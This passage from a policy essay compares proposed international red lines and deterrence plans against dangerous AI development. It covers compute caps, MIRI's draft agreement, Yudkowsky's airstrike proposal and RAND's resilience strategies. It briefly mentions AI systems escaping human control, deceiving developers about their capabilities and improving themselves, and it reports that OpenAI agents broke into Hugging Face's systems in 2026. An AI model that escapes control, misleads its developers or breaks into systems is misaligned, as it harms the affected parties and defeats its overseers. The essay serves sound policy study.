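
A usable declaration would have to cover the forbidden activity, the evidence the government would require, the warning it would give, the consequence and the assurance. It might read:

- Activity: "We will treat it as a threat to our security if AI systems choose, run and judge the research behind a leading model faster than people can check it."
- Evidence standard: "We will act only on evidence from at least two independent kinds of source."
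- Warning step: "We will first raise our concern privately. We will expect the work to pause within three days, and an explanation within 14."
- Consequence: "If the work continues, we will respond in steps, beginning with trade measures, and we rule out no later step."
- Assurance: "We will not act against research that people direct, or against ordinary commercial services, and we will hold our own companies to the same limit."

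The activity adapts the wording drafted earlier for automated AI research, and the annex of examples that it needs could be private.

A government could say that it will respond only if it has two kinds of evidence that a rival has crossed a red line. This would make it harder for frightened leaders to act on one ambiguous report. It would also help them persuade other countries, which have reason to be sceptical. In February 2003, the United States presented the UN Security Council with intelligence about Iraqi weapons that proved largely wrong. However, a rival that knew which two kinds of evidence were required could avoid a response by hiding one of them, so the government should not name them.

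The warning step takes time. In the earlier example with two years of ordinary progress remaining, a government that could respond within a month had nearly six weeks to spare at ten times the usual speed. Giving the rival 14 days to explain would cut that to about four weeks. At 120 times the usual speed, superintelligence would arrive before the explanation was due. The draft therefore asks the rival to pause first. Asking for a pause is compellence, but the rival would give up less by pausing briefly than by shutting down, and it could resume if its explanation was satisfactory.

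The draft specifies the initial response and leaves the rest vague, because a rival is more likely to believe a threat of trade measures than a threat of missile strikes. The rival also has to know why a measure was imposed. Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips the week of the Shenzhen summit, without having declared any red line on AI research. If it later restricted chips because of a violation, Beijing might think this was just another round in the trade dispute, so Washington would have to name the project privately and explain what would end the restriction.

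The current American government would find it difficult to promise to bind its own companies, since Trump has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. Without that promise, Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States objected only to China doing the research.

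## Triggers in published plans

No government has publicly declared a red line on AI development, but researchers and campaigners have proposed several. Some of their plans include a threat of force, while others list what governments should agree to forbid without specifying a response to violations.

### Yudkowsky's call for enforcement

In March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME that the six-month pause many researchers wanted in training the most powerful models was far too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large AI clusters, cap the compute anyone could use for a training run, and lower the cap as algorithms improved, with no exception for armed forces. If a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Abecassis quotes this line, the article's best known, in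 his essay for MIRI.

Yudkowsky's trigger was intelligence that a country outside his proposed ban on large training runs was building a large computing cluster. A government could often check this with satellite images, without knowing anything about the software. The owner's purpose didn't matter, because Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently advanced AI to kill everyone, no matter who built it. He thought nuclear powers should even accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. But he didn't say how large a forbidden cluster was or how to decide that one existed, and the threat would have applied to countries that had never agreed to the ban.

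### The caps in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI researchers supplied many of the missing details in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The drafters would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead:

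- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal unless the coalition grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.
- For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.

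The main ban starts at a hundredth of California's threshold, and below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and to leave a buffer against better algorithms. They added the limit on further training because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models are public, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they could try to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

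The draft's cap of 16 H100s outside monitored sites fits these training limits. On the drafters' assumptions, that many chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster just under the cap would be of little use for a forbidden run. Countries would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. The drafters think a site with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find, but one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

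A cluster of 100,000 H100s, by contrast, would reach 10^24 operations in under three hours, so a government that waited to detect the run would act far too late. Under the draft's dispute procedure, an accused country has five days to explain itself and then 24 hours to admit inspectors if the coalition's leaders order an inspection. In those six days, the cluster could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations, almost as many as the estimate for GPT-5. The draft therefore provides for permanent monitoring at declared sites and makes a large undeclared cluster a violation whatever software it runs.

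### Limits on research

The caps would become less effective if researchers kept finding better algorithms, and a single invention can matter more than years of ordinary progress. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given performance about sevenfold. They would therefore restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including research on training a model across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Research for particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal.

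To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow a significant share of them. But they acknowledge that a project based on a different approach to AI would be harder to detect, because it might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

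These limits would also be more intrusive than hardware limits, because they would make it illegal to pursue or teach some scientific ideas. The drafters compare them to the American "born secret" rule, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Whether that rule is constitutional is unsettled.

### Who could order "Protective Actions"

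The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so members would legally presume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, and would not have to prove intent. A country that secretly trained a model with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore legally count as trying to build it, although people already use dozens of models trained with more compute.

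An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the coalition by consensus. It could act quickly against a third country if the two agreed. But inspecting a suspected site would also need consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

If either did so, the other could still use Article XII, which lets any member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is trying or about to try to develop superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions can include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, and they don't need the council's permission. Between the two superpowers, the trigger would therefore be one government's interpretation of its own intelligence, much as under MAIM, except that both would have agreed beforehand on what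 counts as a violation.

Similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. The drafters state theirs openly to strengthen deterrence, which they consider central to the agreement, and to restrict how members may use force:

- Members should treat force as a last resort. Except in emergencies, they must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
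- An action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- No member may use an action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or extracting resources.
- The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, as soon as security permits.
- The Executive Council reviews each action and can punish misuse, for example by calling for sanctions.
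- Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules.

The public statement is probably the most useful of these safeguards, because the accused state would learn from it which activity to stop and what would end the attack. The review is much weaker, because the council works by consensus and either superpower could presumably veto a finding against itself. The emergency exception is also wide, since a government that wanted to strike early could nearly always claim there was no time for sanctions.

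The drafters base the right to act on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether Article 51 covers attacks that have not yet begun, and training a model is much further from an armed attack than massing troops on a border. Signatories could settle the question among themselves by accepting Article XII, but countries that never signed would not have agreed to it.

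A country that left the agreement would also remain subject to Protective Actions. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its AI clusters and the equipment for making advanced chips. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the drafters want to avoid a repeat. A government that doubted whether its rival would stay in the agreement might hesitate to join one that was so hard to leave.

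The drafters admit there is no political will for such an agreement. They also list its drawbacks, including giving up some beneficial AI and the American technological lead. They argue that these are worth accepting even if the chance of human extinction is only 10 percent.

### Red lines meant for agreement

Other plans set limits for AI developers but don't threaten countries that allow developers to break them. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval and help, seek undue power, or help people make weapons of mass destruction. They also should not be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their developers about whether they could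 cross any of the other lines.

The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. Under deterrence, a rival state has to find evidence that a system has crossed one. Putting the burden on developers works well for a regulator that can withhold a licence, but it would be dangerous as a rule for sabotage, because a rival could then attack any project whose safety it found unproven.

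The Beijing statement also named no one to judge whether a particular act had crossed a red line. OpenAI's agents arguably crossed the line on cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Whether they did depends on how much damage counts as serious, and no international body had the authority to decide that.

*A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit superintelligence for about 20 years. It would also prohibit three kinds of AI that might lead to superintelligence: systems that substantially improve other AI systems, systems able to escape human control, and agents with open-ended goals. Regulators would license large training runs, with international supervision to follow. The prohibition on AI improving AI covers much more than the fully autonomous research that Hendrycks and Khoja would forbid. On a plain reading, leading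 companies have already violated it, so a state that adopted it as a red line would have to compel them to stop.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call gave examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, but left the choice of red lines to governments. By November 2026, Washington and Beijing had announced nothing close to such an agreement, though in 2024 they had accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

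The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. Unlike most proposed red lines, the statement specifies what would end the ban, but it doesn't specify what would violate it. This vagueness probably helped it gather so many signatures, because people who would disagree about a limit in FLOP can still agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

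### Giving middle powers a veto

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, proposed in 2026, would have France, Britain and other willing countries press the superpowers to cooperate. These countries would warn that they might act if a state let AI take over a substantial part of AI research outside a cooperative framework. Other possible triggers are too little openness about how a state uses its compute, and an advantage that others could no longer reverse. The thresholds would be deliberately ambiguous, and the responses would range from market restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, missile strikes.

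The threat is hard to believe at present. A French government that bombed an American data centre would be attacking its most powerful ally, perhaps over a lack of transparency. The strategy assumes that attitudes will change as the dangers of AI become clearer. It also assumes that France would know when to act, partly because French engineers work in the leading laboratories.

The strategy's long-term goal is an international organisation that would hold most of the world's advanced chips at a few remote sites and let members use the AI it developed for approved purposes. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could vote to switch off a project they judged dangerous. Suppose there are 20 members, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of recognising a dangerous project and a 20 percent chance of mistaking a harmless one for dangerous. A 30 percent threshold, or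 six votes, would stop almost every dangerous project but also about one harmless project in five. An 11-vote threshold would almost never stop a harmless project but would miss about a quarter of the dangerous ones.

Real votes wouldn't be independent, because allies share intelligence and often vote together. Even so, a minority vote avoids a serious weakness of MIRI's council, where the accused superpower can block action against itself. A mistaken switch-off also does much less damage than a mistaken airstrike, so members could tolerate more false alarms.

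A plan that eva b announced on the forum LessWrong would likewise begin without the superpowers, with middle powers signing a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The post contrasts this with a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after achieving dominance. Middle powers may have more reason than the superpowers to want a red line, since they have little chance of winning the race, but they have less power to enforce one.

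### RAND's alternatives

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, found no obvious threshold at which a state should attack a rival's AI projects. They also doubted that a state could carry out such an attack. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that if one side reached superintelligence first, it could prevent the attack. Mazarr repeats these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The three researchers also feared that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

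Abecassis shares their complaint about MAIM's red lines but would draw the lines earlier. Mazarr concludes that governments should not threaten to attack AI projects at all.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Many of its advantages would take years to matter, because scientists would have to validate AI's discoveries and factories would have to make the resulting products. On this view, no single moment would give one country complete dominance. The greater danger would be a growing series of separate harms, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes control, and destroying a rival's data centres would not prevent most of them.

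Mazarr therefore proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", which includes a mutual promise not to pre-empt AI progress. The United States would also watch foreign AI programmes closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and strengthen its society against AI-enabled attacks. It would disperse, conceal and harden its AI facilities. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. His strategy would restore the older trigger, so that a state would respond to an attack rather than to a research project.

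Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach in their AGI Rideout strategy, which relies on resilience rather than limits on progress. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes, and to keep as many options as possible afterwards.

Resilience has a large practical advantage over any red line on development, because a government can improve its defences without knowing what happens inside a rival's laboratories. Resilience is much less reassuring if Mazarr is wrong about the pace. He concedes that a single, profound threshold could change the situation, and an intelligence recursion might be one. MIRI's drafters add that some weapons may be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against, and that defences may come too late even where they are possible. The threat of retaliation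 would also not stop an AI system that had escaped its owner.

### Where the plans agree and conflict

| Plan | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Response | What stays permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A bid for AI dominance, above all through fully automated AI research | Each threatened state | Espionage, and inspections if rivals allow them | Sabotage, escalating to physical attack if necessary | Ordinary commercial AI and research directed by people |
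| Yudkowsky, 2023 | A country outside the agreement builds a large cluster | The agreement's members | Intelligence reports | Airstrike | AI trained below a falling compute limit |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Breach of the limits on training, clusters, chips or research | The US and China jointly, or any member under Article XII | Monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence | Sanctions, then Protective Actions | Existing models, small training runs, approved medium ones and research for specific applications |
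| Beijing statement, 2024 | Unapproved self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, damaging cyberattacks or deception | Not specified for individual cases | Developers must show that their systems are safe | Regulation, with no threat between states | Systems shown not to cross the lines |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Superintelligence, AI that improves AI, escape from control or open-ended agents | Regulators, later with international supervision | Licensing and monitoring | Legal prohibition | Licensed AI outside the banned categories |
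| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Left to governments | Left to governments | Left to governments | "Robust" enforcement, not specified | Whatever governments don't forbid |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | All AI short of superintelligence |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy, 2026 | Substantially automated AI research outside a cooperative framework, secrecy about compute or an entrenched lead | Individual states at first, later also an international body and a minority of its members | Intelligence, later continuous monitoring | Market restrictions, sabotage, loss of compute or strikes | Approved uses of shared AI, and research below a compute threshold |
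| RAND's Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout | An attack, not AI development | The attacked state | Attribution of the attack | Retaliation | AI development at any pace |

Automated AI research is the most common concern. MAIM, the Beijing statement, *A Narrow Path* and the Multi-Sovereign strategy all make some version of it a trigger, and MIRI's draft is meant to halt progress before AI can do such research. But the plans differ on how much automation is too much. A company where AI led a quarter of the research under human supervision would be well within MAIM's limits. It might also satisfy the Beijing statement, which permits self-improvement with human approval, but it would probably violate *A Narrow Path*.

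MIRI's compute limits and MAIM's red lines don't always apply to the same projects. People who design a programming model and train it with 10^25 FLOP would exceed MIRI's limit tenfold without doing anything that MAIM is meant to stop. Thousands of copies of an older model doing AI research on their own would cross MAIM's clearest red line before they had trained anything. MIRI's compute caps wouldn't cover that work, so the coalition would have to rely on its limits on research.

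The plans conflict most directly over whether AI facilities should be easy to attack. MIRI's plan would concentrate chips at known sites, partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary, and the Multi-Sovereign strategy would put them far from cities for the same reason. Mazarr would disperse and hide the chips. If the United States followed his advice while China followed MIRI's, China would see American chips disappearing into small, hidden sites and could reasonably conclude that the United States was preparing to build superintelligence in secret.

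There is more agreement about early steps. MIRI suggests that, before any ban, the United States and China notify each other of major training runs, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems each year, and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Mazarr also wants transparency and public assurances, though he would use them to support a promise not to attack. The two governments could start on these measures without first agreeing on a trigger.
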